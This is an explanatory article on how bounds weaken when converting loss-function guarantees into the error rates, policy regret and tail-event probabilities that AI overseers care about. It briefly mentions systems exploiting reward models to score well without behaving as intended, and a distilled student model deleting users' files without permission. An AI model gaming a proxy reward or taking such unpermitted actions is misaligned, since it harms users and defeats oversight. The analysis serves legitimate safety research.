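# How guarantees weaken when converting between loss functions in AI oversight

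## Loss functions and the quantities overseers care about

A loss function assigns a number to each output of a machine learning model, with lower numbers for better outputs. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over a large set of examples. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in existing text. Their loss at this stage depends on the probability they gave the token that came next.

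Overseers, the people who decide whether a system is safe to use, usually care about quantities other than the loss, such as how often a filter lets a dangerous request through, how good a model's behaviour is by a standard that nobody can measure directly, or how likely a catastrophic output is. To draw conclusions about these quantities from a small loss, they need a mathematical argument that converts a limit on the loss into a limit on the quantity they care about. Many such arguments weaken the guarantee, often by replacing the loss with its square root.

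Developers have begun to propose loss figures as a basis for safety rules. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should compare their models by log loss and use the figure to inform shared safety standards. At the same time, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its own models on a fixed set of code that they had not trained on. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

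### Why developers train on smooth losses

Consider a harm classifier, a model that reads a request and estimates the probability that it is harmful. The system blocks the request if the estimate is above one half. The overseer cares about the number of wrong decisions, but that number is hard to train on. Suppose the classifier gives a harmful request a probability of 0.30, and a small change to its parameters would raise this to 0.31. The change is an improvement, but the system still allows the request, so the number of wrong decisions stays the same. Training methods find the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and they cannot find one if small changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged.

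Minimising the number of mistakes a classifier makes on a dataset is typically NP-hard, as *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) points out, which means that no efficient general method is known. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, which changes only a little when the prediction changes a little, and then turn the prediction into a decision. According to *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a surrogate is convenient if it is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's output scores, because gradient methods then work efficiently.

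Sometimes the quantity of interest, such as how good an answer is, also can't be measured directly. Developers instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, and use these preferences to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores responses in place of the true reward. *Learning Theory*, the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), counts reward models and preference classifiers among the proxies that a system can exploit to score well without behaving as intended.

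### Four measures of error

One example illustrates all four. Suppose that 70% of the requests in a group the classifier cannot distinguish are harmful, and that the classifier assigns each request in the group a 0.6 probability of being harmful.

*Squared error* is the average squared difference between a prediction and the true value. If the prediction is 0.6, the squared difference is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for a harmful request (true value 1) and 0.6² = 0.36 for a harmless one (true value 0). If 70% of requests are harmful, the average is 0.22. For yes-or-no outcomes, forecasters call squared error the Brier score.

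*Log loss*, also called cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened, measured in nats. If a model gives every request a 0.6 probability of being harmful, its loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats on each harmful request and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats on each harmless one, for an average of 0.632 when 70% of requests are harmful. Squared error on a probability cannot exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that then happens. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can't keep playing.

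*Classification error* is the share of wrong decisions. Since 0.6 is above one half, the system blocks all of these requests, including the 30% that are harmless, so the error is 0.30. An output of 0.51 or 0.99 would give the same error.

*KL divergence* compares two probability distributions. KL(P‖Q) is the average under P of ln(P/Q). If P is the true frequencies (0.7, 0.3) and Q is the classifier's estimates (0.6, 0.4), KL(P‖Q) is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216 nats. Reversing the order gives KL(Q‖P) = 0.0226 nats. The two can differ greatly when one distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome that the other makes fairly likely. When P is the target that a model should match and Q is the model, KL(P‖Q) is called the forward KL and averages over the target's outputs. KL(Q‖P) is called the reverse KL and averages over the model's outputs.

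### Excess loss

None of the first three losses can reach zero in this example, because the classifier's input doesn't distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones. The best possible forecast is 0.7, and it still has an expected squared error of 0.21. *Excess loss* is a model's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any model could reach.

| Loss | Forecast of 0.6 | Lowest possible | Excess |
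|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.2200 | 0.2100 | 0.0100 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.6325 | 0.6109 | 0.0216 |
| Classification error | 0.3000 | 0.3000 | 0 |

The excess squared error is the square of the gap between 0.6 and 0.7. The excess log loss is the KL divergence, and this holds for any P and Q. The expected log loss of Q is the average under P of −ln Q. Its lowest possible value, reached when Q equals P, is the average under P of −ln P. The difference between the two is the average under P of ln P − ln Q, which is the definition of KL(P‖Q). *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the same result as one case of a general construction, in which every loss that rewards honest probabilities has its own divergence.

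Their review also explains why conversions are needed. Any two such losses agree on which forecast is perfect, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose the true probabilities of "yes" on two questions are 0.01 and 0.5. Model A answers 0.0001 and 0.5, and model B answers 0.01 and 0.6. A is far better by squared error, since its one mistake adds about 0.0001 and B's adds 0.01. B is better by log loss, at 0.020 nats against 0.036, because A has understated a rare event a hundredfold. An overseer worried about rare events would want to know which loss the developer had reported.

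Overseers can rarely measure excess loss. A test set yields the 0.6325 in the table but not the 0.6109, which depends on true frequencies that nobody knows. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that a language model's log loss is an upper limit on its KL divergence, and that in general this limit is all one can estimate. In the example, the limit would be about 29 times too high. They note an exception for distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model whose probabilities are available. Comparing models is also easier, because the unknown minimum is the same for every model scored on the same data and so cancels. A fall of 0.156 in OpenAI's log loss is therefore an estimate of the fall in KL divergence, although the amount of divergence that remains is still unknown.

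### The transfer function and the square root

A *transfer function* ζ converts a bound on a surrogate's excess loss into a bound on a target quantity. If the surrogate has excess loss ε, the target quantity is at most ζ(ε). Frongillo and Waggoner require that ζ be continuous at zero, with ζ(0) = 0, and that the bound hold for every model and every data distribution. Any surrogate with such a function is *consistent*, meaning that the target quantity goes to zero as the surrogate's excess loss does. Consistency doesn't determine how fast the target quantity shrinks. That rate depends on the shape of ζ.

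The best general case is linear, where ζ(ε) is a constant times ε. Frongillo and Waggoner proved that consistent surrogates made of flat pieces have a linear ζ. The standard example is the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line until the model is right by a set margin and is zero from there on. They also proved that ζ can shrink no faster than the square root of ε for surrogates that are smooth and curve upwards around the point where the decision flips. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, 2024) gives upper and lower bounds of the same order for the smooth losses in common use. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) says that developers mostly train neural networks with these losses. Cao and colleagues built a smooth, convex loss with a linear ζ, so smoothness alone does not force the square-root rate.

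The root comes from the flat bottom of a smooth bowl. Close to the minimum, a step away from the best prediction raises the loss by roughly the square of the step. If the harm from a bad prediction grows in proportion to the step itself, recovering the harm from the loss means undoing the square. Here is what that does to the numbers, taking the constant in front as 1:

| Excess loss | Linear bound | Square-root bound | Examples needed if excess loss is 1/n |
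|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

An excess loss of 0.0001 supports a bound of only 0.01. If the excess loss falls as 1/n with n training examples, the bound falls as 1/√n. To make the bound ten times smaller, the developer has to make the excess loss a hundred times smaller, which at that rate takes a hundred times as much data. The ratio of the square-root bound to the excess loss also grows as training improves, from 10 in the first row to 1,000 in the last. An overseer who wants a failure probability below one in a million would need an excess loss below one in a trillion.

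Developers still have reason to use smooth losses. Frongillo and Waggoner observe that a piecewise-linear surrogate's excess will probably fall only as 1/√n, a rate that carries over to the target unchanged. A smooth surrogate's excess typically falls as 1/n, and converting to the target takes the square root, so both give 1/√n. Some of the apparent loss is also a matter of units, since a squared error of 0.0001 means a typical error of 0.01. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the mean absolute error, which involves no square, is a better guide than the mean squared error to how far a learned policy falls short of optimal.

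### Three quantities to bound

When a system turns a score into an action, overseers care first about wrong decisions, so the relevant quantity is the excess classification error. For example, a harm classifier blocks or allows a request, and a reward model picks the better of two responses. Developers train both with log loss or something close to it.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions or responses, such as a language model. When a developer optimises a policy against a reward model, policy regret is the true reward of a good comparison policy minus the true reward of the policy obtained. A reward model with a small average error may still lead to a poor policy, because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that low squared error "may translate loosely"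 to good decisions, and their basic bound on the shortfall is a constant times the square root of the excess squared error.

Overseers also care about the probability of a tail event, a very unlikely outcome that would do serious harm. For example, an overseer who has tested a teacher model at length and found it safe may want to know whether a student distilled from it is safe too, given that the KL divergence between them is small. Tail events also matter for any deployed system in which a single mistake is unacceptable. UK AISI notes that even when developers keep training on fresh data from deployment, the guarantee holds only on average, and single errors could still occur.

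### Worst case and typical case

A transfer function gives an upper bound on the target quantity, whose actual value may be much lower. In the running example, the excess squared error is 0.01, so the usual bound on excess classification error, twice the square root of that, is 0.2. The actual excess is zero because 0.6 and 0.7 are both above one half. The bound of 0.2 is too weak to show that the classifier makes good decisions, but it does not imply that the decisions are bad.

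A matching lower bound shows that no better transfer function holds for every case, but it doesn't show that typical cases reach the limit. In classification, the cases that reach it are near-ties. Suppose 51% of some group of requests are harmful and the classifier's estimate is just under 0.5. The decision is wrong, and the excess squared error is barely above 0.0001, but the excess classification error is 0.02, almost exactly what the bound allows. If 70% are harmful, a wrong decision still requires an estimate below 0.5, so the excess squared error is at least 0.04, while the excess classification error is 0.4. The ratio of excess classification error to excess squared error is therefore at most 10 at 70% harmful, compared with 200 at 51% and 2,000 at 50.1%. Frongillo and Waggoner prove more generally that the transfer is linear for any single distribution of outcomes, and that the square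 root appears only because one function has to cover distributions arbitrarily close to a tie. A classifier that receives mostly clear cases will do much better than the bound, though an adversary who can choose the requests may send it mostly unclear ones.

Experiments show gaps of this kind in language models too. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task and tracked KL divergence and coverage, the degree to which a model gives the responses it learned from enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. Their KL-based bound on poor coverage is tight for a worst-case pair of models, but in the experiment it was "overly conservative" because KL divergence grew in proportion to response length while coverage did not get worse. They also found that during training KL divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, so a falling bound does not imply that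 the quantity it bounds is falling.

Models with equal losses can likewise have different outcomes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. No bound computed from the pretraining loss could have distinguished the two models. Much of the difference in their scores came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

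## From errors in probability to wrong decisions

Let q be the harm classifier's estimate of the probability that a request is harmful. The system blocks the request if q is above one half. A small excess loss limits how many avoidable mistakes the system makes, and the limit follows in three steps.

### Deriving the bound

Let p be the true probability that a request is harmful, given all the information available to the classifier. Blocking the request is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and allowing it is a mistake with probability p. If p is above one half, blocking is the better choice, and allowing the request adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the chance of a mistake. In general, the worse choice adds 2|p − ½| to that chance.

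The system makes the worse choice only when q and p lie on opposite sides of one half. The distance from p to q then includes the whole distance from p to one half, so |p − ½| is at most |p − q|. The excess on any request is therefore at most 2|p − q|, and averaging over requests gives

excess classification error ≤ 2 × average |p − q|.

The last step uses the fact that an average of absolute values never exceeds the square root of the average square. The average of (p − q)² is the excess squared error, so

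excess classification error ≤ 2√(excess squared error).

Only the last step introduces a square root. An overseer who knew the average of |p − q| could convert it linearly, but nobody observes p. The average absolute difference between q and the labels (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) is a different quantity. If p is 0.55, the expected difference is 0.55(1 − q) + 0.45q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a developer who trains on this loss gets estimates near 0 or 1 and learns nothing about how close p was to 0.5. Mao and two co-authors list a linear bound for this loss, with a constant equal to the number of classes, here 2. But the loss isn't convex in the model's scores, which makes it harder to minimise.

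For log loss, the excess on one request is the KL divergence between (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q). As q moves away from p, this divergence changes at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, the rate is at least 4|q − p| in size. Adding it up from p to q gives an excess log loss of at least 2(p − q)². The excess squared error is therefore at most half the excess log loss, and

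excess classification error ≤ √(2 × excess log loss).

Mao and co-authors list the constant for log loss as √2, however many classes there are. Generalised cross-entropy, a relative of log loss that tolerates mislabelled examples better, has the constant √(2nᵅ) for n classes, where α is a setting between 0 and 1. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.5, that is about 8, compared with 1.4 for log loss. They suggest that this partly explains why log loss is so popular.

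### A case that attains the bound

Suppose 55% of requests are harmful, but the classifier cannot tell them from harmless ones and estimates every request's probability of harm at just under 0.5. The system therefore allows every request and is wrong 55% of the time. Blocking them all would be wrong 45% of the time, so the excess classification error is 0.10. The excess squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025, and 2√0.0025 is exactly 0.10. The excess log loss is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.5) = 0.0050 nats, and √(2 × 0.0050) is also 0.10.

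The same construction works at any smaller error. With a true probability of 0.505, the excess classification error is 0.01 and the excess squared error is 0.000025, so the bound is again exact. Therefore, no tighter bound based on squared error alone can hold for every classifier and every set of requests.

However, the bound is exact only if the gap between p and q is the same on every request. Suppose that 1% of requests are like those in the example and that the classifier's estimates are perfect on the other 99%. The excess classification error is then 0.001, but the excess squared error is 0.000025, which gives a bound of 0.01 on the excess classification error. The bound is ten times too high because it uses only the average squared error. A few moderate errors can produce the same average as many tiny ones, and many tiny errors at near-ties would cause more excess classification error.

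### Hinge loss and smooth losses

The bound for hinge loss has no square root. The classifier gives each request a score s, and the system blocks the request if s is positive. The loss is max(0, 1 − s) on a harmful request and max(0, 1 + s) on a harmless one. If 55% of requests are harmful and s is between −1 and 1, the expected loss is 1 − 0.10s, which has a minimum of 0.90 at s = 1. A classifier that wrongly allows these requests has a score of zero or less, so its expected loss is at least 1 and its excess hinge loss is at least 0.10. Its excess classification error is also 0.10. For any probability p that a request is harmful, the smallest excess hinge loss of a wrong decision equals its excess classification error, so excess classification error is at most excess hinge loss.

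Frongillo and Waggoner proved a linear transfer for consistent, convex surrogates made of finitely many flat pieces, such as hinge loss. Their proof builds on the linear bound that holds for any single distribution of outcomes. For a smooth loss, the constant in that bound grows without limit as the distribution approaches a tie. A loss made of flat pieces has only finitely many sets of best predictions, and only the distributions at the corners of the regions where each set is best need checking. The largest of those finitely many constants works for every distribution.

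Their square-root limit for smooth losses requires that the loss's gradient not change abruptly and that the expected loss curve upwards (be strongly convex) near a score where two decisions tie. To prove the limit, they hold the score at the tie and let the true probability approach one half. The target's excess shrinks in proportion to the probability's distance from one half, and the surrogate's excess shrinks in proportion to the square of that distance, as in the step from 0.55 to 0.505 above. The curvature is needed only near the tie, so the theorem covers exponential loss, which isn't strongly convex overall. For two classes, Mao and co-authors need only a convex, twice continuously differentiable loss with non-zero slope and positive curvature at a score of zero.

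Excess hinge loss falls more slowly as training data grows, and hinge loss also provides no probabilities. The best score is 1 whether 55% or 95% of similar requests are harmful. An overseer could not use these scores to send close calls to a human reviewer, or to start blocking at a 10% chance of harm instead of 50%.

### A smooth loss with a linear bound

Cao and colleagues built a smooth, convex loss that avoids the square root. The theorem on smooth losses requires the loss to be curved at the tie, and theirs is straight there. Their construction works for any problem with finitely many possible decisions.

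The construction starts from the Fenchel–Young loss, a general recipe that turns a convex function of probabilities into a loss on scores. Negative entropy, for example, gives ordinary log loss. The construction then subtracts the lowest achievable target error from the convex function. For classification with two classes, this error is min(p, 1 − p), which has a sharp corner at p = ½. The recipe turns the corner into a straight stretch in the loss, while the curvature of the entropy term keeps the loss smooth.

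For two classes the result is simple enough to write out. Let s be the score for "harmful" minus the score for "harmless". On a harmful request the loss is

- ln(1 + e^(1−s)) if s is above 1,
- ln 2 + (1 − s)/2 if s is between −1 and 1,
- ln(e + e^(−s)) if s is below −1.

The pieces join without a jump in value or slope. For a harmless request, the loss uses the same formula with the sign of s reversed.

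The bound is linear because the excess loss is the sum of a KL divergence, which is never negative, and a weighted average of the decisions' excess classification errors. The score s determines the weights, which sum to one. When s is between −1 and 1, the weight on blocking is (1 + s)/2. The system takes the decision with the larger weight, which is at least one half, so that decision's excess classification error is at most twice the excess loss. In the example with 55% harmful requests and a score just under zero, the KL divergence is 0.005 and the weighted average is 0.05, half the excess classification error of 0.10. The excess loss is 0.055, eleven times the excess log loss for the same mistake.

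| Loss | Bound on excess classification error, given excess loss ε | Lowest excess loss for a wrong decision at p = 0.55 | Gives probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2√ε | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Log loss | √(2ε) | 0.0050 | Yes |
| Hinge loss | ε | 0.10 | No |
| Convolutional Fenchel–Young | 2ε | 0.055 | Yes |

Unlike hinge loss, this loss still yields probability estimates. The score that minimizes it is above 1 or below −1 unless p is exactly one half, and a shifted logistic function of that score recovers p. Earlier researchers had conjectured that no loss could have both a linear bound and a probability estimate.

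With N possible decisions, the constant is N, which can make the bound useless. For example, a filter that attaches 20 yes-or-no tags to each request has about a million possible outputs, so its constant is about a million. If the target loss is the number of wrong tags, Cao and colleagues can reduce the constant to 21 by choosing the weights carefully. A system that picks its decision at random according to the weights has a constant of 1, but overseers may not want a safety filter that acts at random.

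*Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) also uses a straight middle section, replacing the part of a standard convex loss around a score of zero with a line of slope −1. The resulting loss is still convex and smooth, and it has a linear bound. Without this change, exponential loss and squared hinge loss have square-root bounds.

### When true probabilities stay away from one half

Overseers can also get a linear bound from ordinary squared error or log loss if no request is close to a tie. Suppose that every p is at least m/2 away from one half. A wrong decision then requires |p − q| ≥ m/2. Its excess is at most 2|p − q|, which equals 2(p − q)²/|p − q| and so is at most 4(p − q)²/m. Averaging gives

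excess classification error ≤ 4 × (excess squared error)/m.

For log loss the bound is 2 × (excess log loss)/m.

With m = 0.1, p is never between 0.45 and 0.55, and an excess squared error of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.004 instead of the square-root bound of 0.02. The two bounds are equal at an excess squared error of 0.0025, the value in the worked example, and above that the square-root bound is tighter. In general, the margin improves the bound only when the typical error in the estimates is below m/2.

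*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls this Massart's noise condition and shows that convex losses can have linear bounds under it. According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), this condition is often stronger than those that only limit how common near-ties are.

The guarantee still holds in a weaker form when a few requests are near ties. If a share δ of requests is closer to a tie than m/2, each of them adds less than m to the excess, and the bound becomes 4 × (excess squared error)/m + mδ. With 5% of requests near a tie, m = 0.1 and an excess squared error of 0.0001, the bound is 0.004 + 0.005 = 0.009, still less than half of the square-root bound.

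Between the two extremes, the exponent depends on how quickly near-ties become rarer as the true probability approaches one half. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the classifier with the largest excess classification error for a given excess squared error is wrong only on the requests closest to one half. If it is wrong on all requests between 0.45 and 0.55, with estimates just on the wrong side of one half, its excess squared error is 0.000083 and its excess classification error is 0.005, compared with a square-root bound of 0.018. Here the excess classification error grows as the two-thirds power of the excess squared error. *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) gives the general form of the exponent, which is 1/(2 − α) for losses with a square-root rate, where α is 0 if near-ties can be arbitrarily common, ½ for an even spread, and 1 if there are none. It also proves bounds with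 the same exponent under a condition that depends on the model as well as the data.

#### Human judgements

If the labels come from people, p is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would call the request harmful. A margin of m = 0.4 means that at least 70% of raters agree on every request. Raters are likely to agree this much when the rule is explicit and the facts are in front of them, as when checking whether a response contains a credit card number. They would often fall short of 70% agreement on borderline insults, political content and comparisons between two nearly identical answers.

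Developers can widen the margin by collecting several votes per request and training on the majority. If 60% of raters would call a request harmful, a majority of 25 independent raters does so about 85% of the time, which raises this request's m from 0.2 to 0.69. Voting does not widen the margin for a request that splits raters evenly. Dropping contested requests from the data also creates a margin, but the guarantee then covers only the requests that remain.

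Agreement among raters also isn't enough to keep p away from one half if they know more than the classifier. Raters who know whether a locksmith or a burglar is asking how to pick a lock may all agree on whether the request is harmful, but for a classifier that sees only the question, p is still near one half. Checking for such cases takes many labels. With one label per request, an overseer cannot tell a p of 0.55 from a p of 0.95, and even 100 labels on the same request leave a standard error of about 0.05 in the estimate of p.

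### Restricted model classes

The bounds so far measure excess loss relative to the best conceivable classifier. A developer searches only the models that a given architecture can represent, called the model class. If this class is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't contain the best conceivable classifier, the model with the lowest squared error may make more mistakes than another model in the class.

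Suppose a classifier's only input is how often a request names a certain chemical, and its estimate of the probability of harm must have the form q = ½ + w × count, where training sets the number w. Ninety per cent of requests name the chemical once, and 55% of these are harmful. The other 10% name it ten times, and 30% of these are harmful. The best w by squared error is −0.014, because squared error gives the requests with a count of ten the most weight in setting w. The estimates are then 0.49 and 0.36, both below ½, so the system allows everything and is wrong 52.5% of the time. Any small positive w would block everything and be wrong 47.5% of the time. More data would not remove this gap of five percentage points, because training has already reached the lowest squared error possible for an estimate of this form.

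H-consistency bounds, where H stands for the model class, account for this. They have the form

excess target error within H + target gap ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss within H + surrogate gap),

where Γ plays the role of the transfer function and "within H" means measured from the best model in the class. Each gap, called a *minimizability gap*, is the lowest average loss of any single model in H minus the average of the lowest losses that models in H could reach on each input separately. In the example, one w cannot suit both groups, although some w suits each. The squared-error gap is 0.0040 and the classification gap is 0.04. With zero excess squared error within the class, the bound on the excess classification error within the class is 2√0.0040 − 0.04, or about 0.087. The actual figure is 0.05.

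Mao and co-authors show that under general assumptions any bound of this kind must include the gaps. Both gaps are zero if H contains every function, and also in realizable cases, where H contains the best classifier. They consider the realizable case especially relevant to large neural networks. If they are right, the ordinary bounds apply to such networks unchanged. But an overseer would need evidence that the case is realizable, and a low training loss by itself does not provide any.

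### What this means for preference losses

A preference model scores two responses to the same prompt, and it ranks them correctly if it gives the higher score to the one people prefer. Developers usually train it with the logistic loss, which is log loss applied to the difference between the scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same loss to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

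Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that no useful H-consistency bound for these losses covers every distribution of preferences. They make three assumptions about the model class. First, for any positive tolerance, there is a pair of responses whose scores no model in the class separates by more than that tolerance. Second, for any single pair, some model in the class ranks it correctly. Third, the class includes the model that scores everything zero. Under these assumptions, Γ must be at least 1 everywhere, so the bound allows a ranking error of 100% even when the excess loss within the class is zero.

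The proof uses a single pair of responses. Suppose everyone prefers the second response, and no model in the class can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. The model that scores everything zero has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The best model in the class has a loss of at least 0.688, so the zero model's excess loss is below 0.005. Some model in the class ranks the pair correctly, but the zero model ranks it incorrectly because ties go to the first response. Lowering the 0.01 limit brings the zero model's excess loss arbitrarily close to zero, while its ranking error stays at 1.

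This doesn't contradict the bound √(2 × excess log loss), where the excess is measured against the best conceivable model. That model's loss is zero here, so the zero model's excess is 0.693 and the bound is above 1. *Mind the Gap* also states the result more strongly in its abstract than in its theorem. The abstract says that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but in the proof only the excess within the class approaches zero, and the loss itself stays near 0.69. A loss near zero does limit the ranking error, because every wrongly ranked pair adds at least ln 2 to the total. An average loss of 0.07 nats, for example, means that at most about 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order. This limit is weak when people disagree, because the loss then can't come near zero. If 70% of people agree on each pair, even perfect estimates have a loss of 0.61 nats,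 which only limits the error to 88%.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on whether the model class is misspecified. Mohri and Zhong show that the gap for the logistic loss is zero if the class contains the true reward function and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards sets the odds of preferring one response to the other. No model outside the class can then do better than the best one in it, so the square-root bound holds. They show that the gap is also zero if there are finitely many pairs, people agree on all of them, and some model ranks them all correctly, because multiplying that model's scores by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

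Mohri and Zhong's general remedy is a margin between scores. If every model in the class separated the scores of every pair of responses by at least γ, the DPO loss would transfer linearly with the constant 1/(βγ), where β is a scaling factor in the loss. But a neural network whose preference between two responses flips as the prompt changes can't keep this margin, because its scores change continuously and their difference must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong instead subtract γ from the score difference inside the loss, which encourages a margin without requiring one. The resulting bound is linear but has an extra term for how far the models in the class fall short of the margin. In their variant, SA-DPO, the margin is proportional to how much the two responses differ in meaning.

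They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On held-out pairs with clearly different responses, DPO ranked 76.6% correctly and SA-DPO 79.0%. On the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, DPO ranked 59.0% correctly, SA-DPO 70.0%, and SimPO, which uses the same margin for every pair, 65.0%. DPO does far better than the theorem's worst case, but it is weakest on the kind of pair the proof uses, where the two responses are nearly alike.

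## From KL divergence to the probability of an event

Suppose a developer has tested a teacher model, the target P, at length and estimates that it deletes a user's files without permission in one task per million. The developer then trains a student, the model Q, to imitate the teacher, and the KL divergence between them is 0.02 nats. An overseer wants an upper limit on how often the student deletes files without permission.

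### Total variation, Hellinger distance and chi-squared

KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose the target's outputs fall into two equally likely groups, and the model makes each output in one group 1.2 times as likely as the target does and each output in the other group 0.8 times as likely.

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The event "the output is in the favoured half" has probability 0.5 under the target and 0.6 under the model. No other event has a larger difference, so the total variation is 0.1.

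*Squared Hellinger distance* is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that share no outcomes. Here it is 0.0101. Some authors, including Chen and colleagues, halve the sum.

*Chi-squared divergence* is the average, under the base distribution, of (ratio of the two probabilities − 1)². With the target as the base, the ratio always differs from 1 by 0.2, so the divergence is 0.2² = 0.04.

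In this example, the forward KL is 0.0204 nats and the reverse KL is 0.0201. Both are about half the chi-squared divergence and about twice the squared Hellinger distance. These proportions hold approximately whenever every probability ratio is close to 1, but they can be far off when a rare output becomes much more or less likely.

### Pinsker's inequality

Let A be any event, with probability p under the target and q under the model. Someone could learn what the output was in two steps, by finding out whether A happened and then which output it was. KL divergence splits in the same way:

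KL(P‖Q) = kl(p, q) + p × (KL within A) + (1 − p) × (KL outside A).

Here kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence for two outcomes, and "KL within A" compares the two distributions given that A happened. Since KL divergence is never negative, kl(p, q) is at most KL(P‖Q).

The derivation for log loss in the previous section showed that kl(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². Therefore |p − q| is at most √(KL/2). This holds for every event, including the one with the largest difference, so

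total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

This is Pinsker's inequality. Total variation is the same in both directions, so either KL divergence can go on the right.

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) show in *Fano's inequality for random variables* that the reduction to a yes-or-no event also works for Hellinger distance, chi-squared and every other f-divergence. It also works for scores between 0 and 1, so an overseer can apply it to an average harm rating. Because these divergences are convex, the average KL over prompts limits the change in the average probability of the event.

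*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the inequality to Pinsker in 1964, with further versions by Csiszár and Kullback in 1967. Kullback's version adds a fourth-power term, but at a total variation of 0.1 this raises the lower bound on KL only from 0.02 to 0.02004. Pinsker's inequality is already almost exact there. In the example with two halves, it gives an upper bound of 0.101 on the total variation, which is 0.100.

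Pinsker's inequality is useless once KL exceeds 2 nats, because √(KL/2) is then greater than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), never exceeds 1. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), it is the tighter of the two above 1.594 nats. At 5 nats, however, it gives 0.997, which is barely below the trivial bound of 1.

### An event of probability one in a million

Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit on |p − q| whether the event is common or rare, so the limit is looser than necessary for rare events. The derivation for log loss replaced q(1 − q) with its largest value, ¼. When q is 0.02, q(1 − q) is only about 0.02, so kl(p, q) grows about 13 times faster than it would with ¼. An overseer who knows p can get a tighter limit by solving kl(p, q) = 0.02 for q numerically.

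The table lists the highest probability the student could assign to deleting files when the teacher assigns it 0.000001. The limits in the left column describe about the same overall difference between the models, since the example with two halves matches them all to within rounding.

| What the overseer knows | Highest probability under the model | Multiple of the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
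| KL of 0.02 in either direction, by Pinsker | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| Chi-squared of 0.04, averaged under the model | 0.038 | 38,000 |
| Forward KL of 0.02, exact | 0.020 | 20,000 |
| Squared Hellinger distance of 0.01, exact | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| Reverse KL of 0.02, exact | 0.0029 | 2,900 |
| Chi-squared of 0.04, averaged under the target | 0.00020 | 200 |
| Model gives no output more than 1.2 times the target's probability | 0.0000012 | 1.2 |

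Except for Pinsker's, none of these figures can be improved without more information, because a model that gives the event the listed probability and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs by the same factor reaches the limit exactly.

#### Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, and the target almost never deletes files. If the target deletes files with probability p and the model does so with probability q, the event contributes p ln(p/q) to the average, which is only about −0.00001. The divergence comes almost entirely from the other outputs, which must all become slightly less likely for the model to give the event probability q. They contribute −ln(1 − q), which reaches 0.02 at q = 0.0198. This contribution is the same whether the probability taken from them goes to harmless rephrasings or to deleting files, and whether the target deletes files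 once in a trillion tasks or never.

Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so the event's term is q ln(q/p). At q = 0.0029 the logarithm is about 8, so the event adds 0.023 nats. The other outputs subtract about 0.003, for a total of 0.02. For a given q, lowering p increases the event's term only logarithmically, so the limit on q falls slowly. If the target's probability fell from one in a million to one in a trillion, the limit under reverse KL would fall only from 0.0029 to 0.0010. A finite reverse KL guarantees that the model never produces the event only if the target never produces it.

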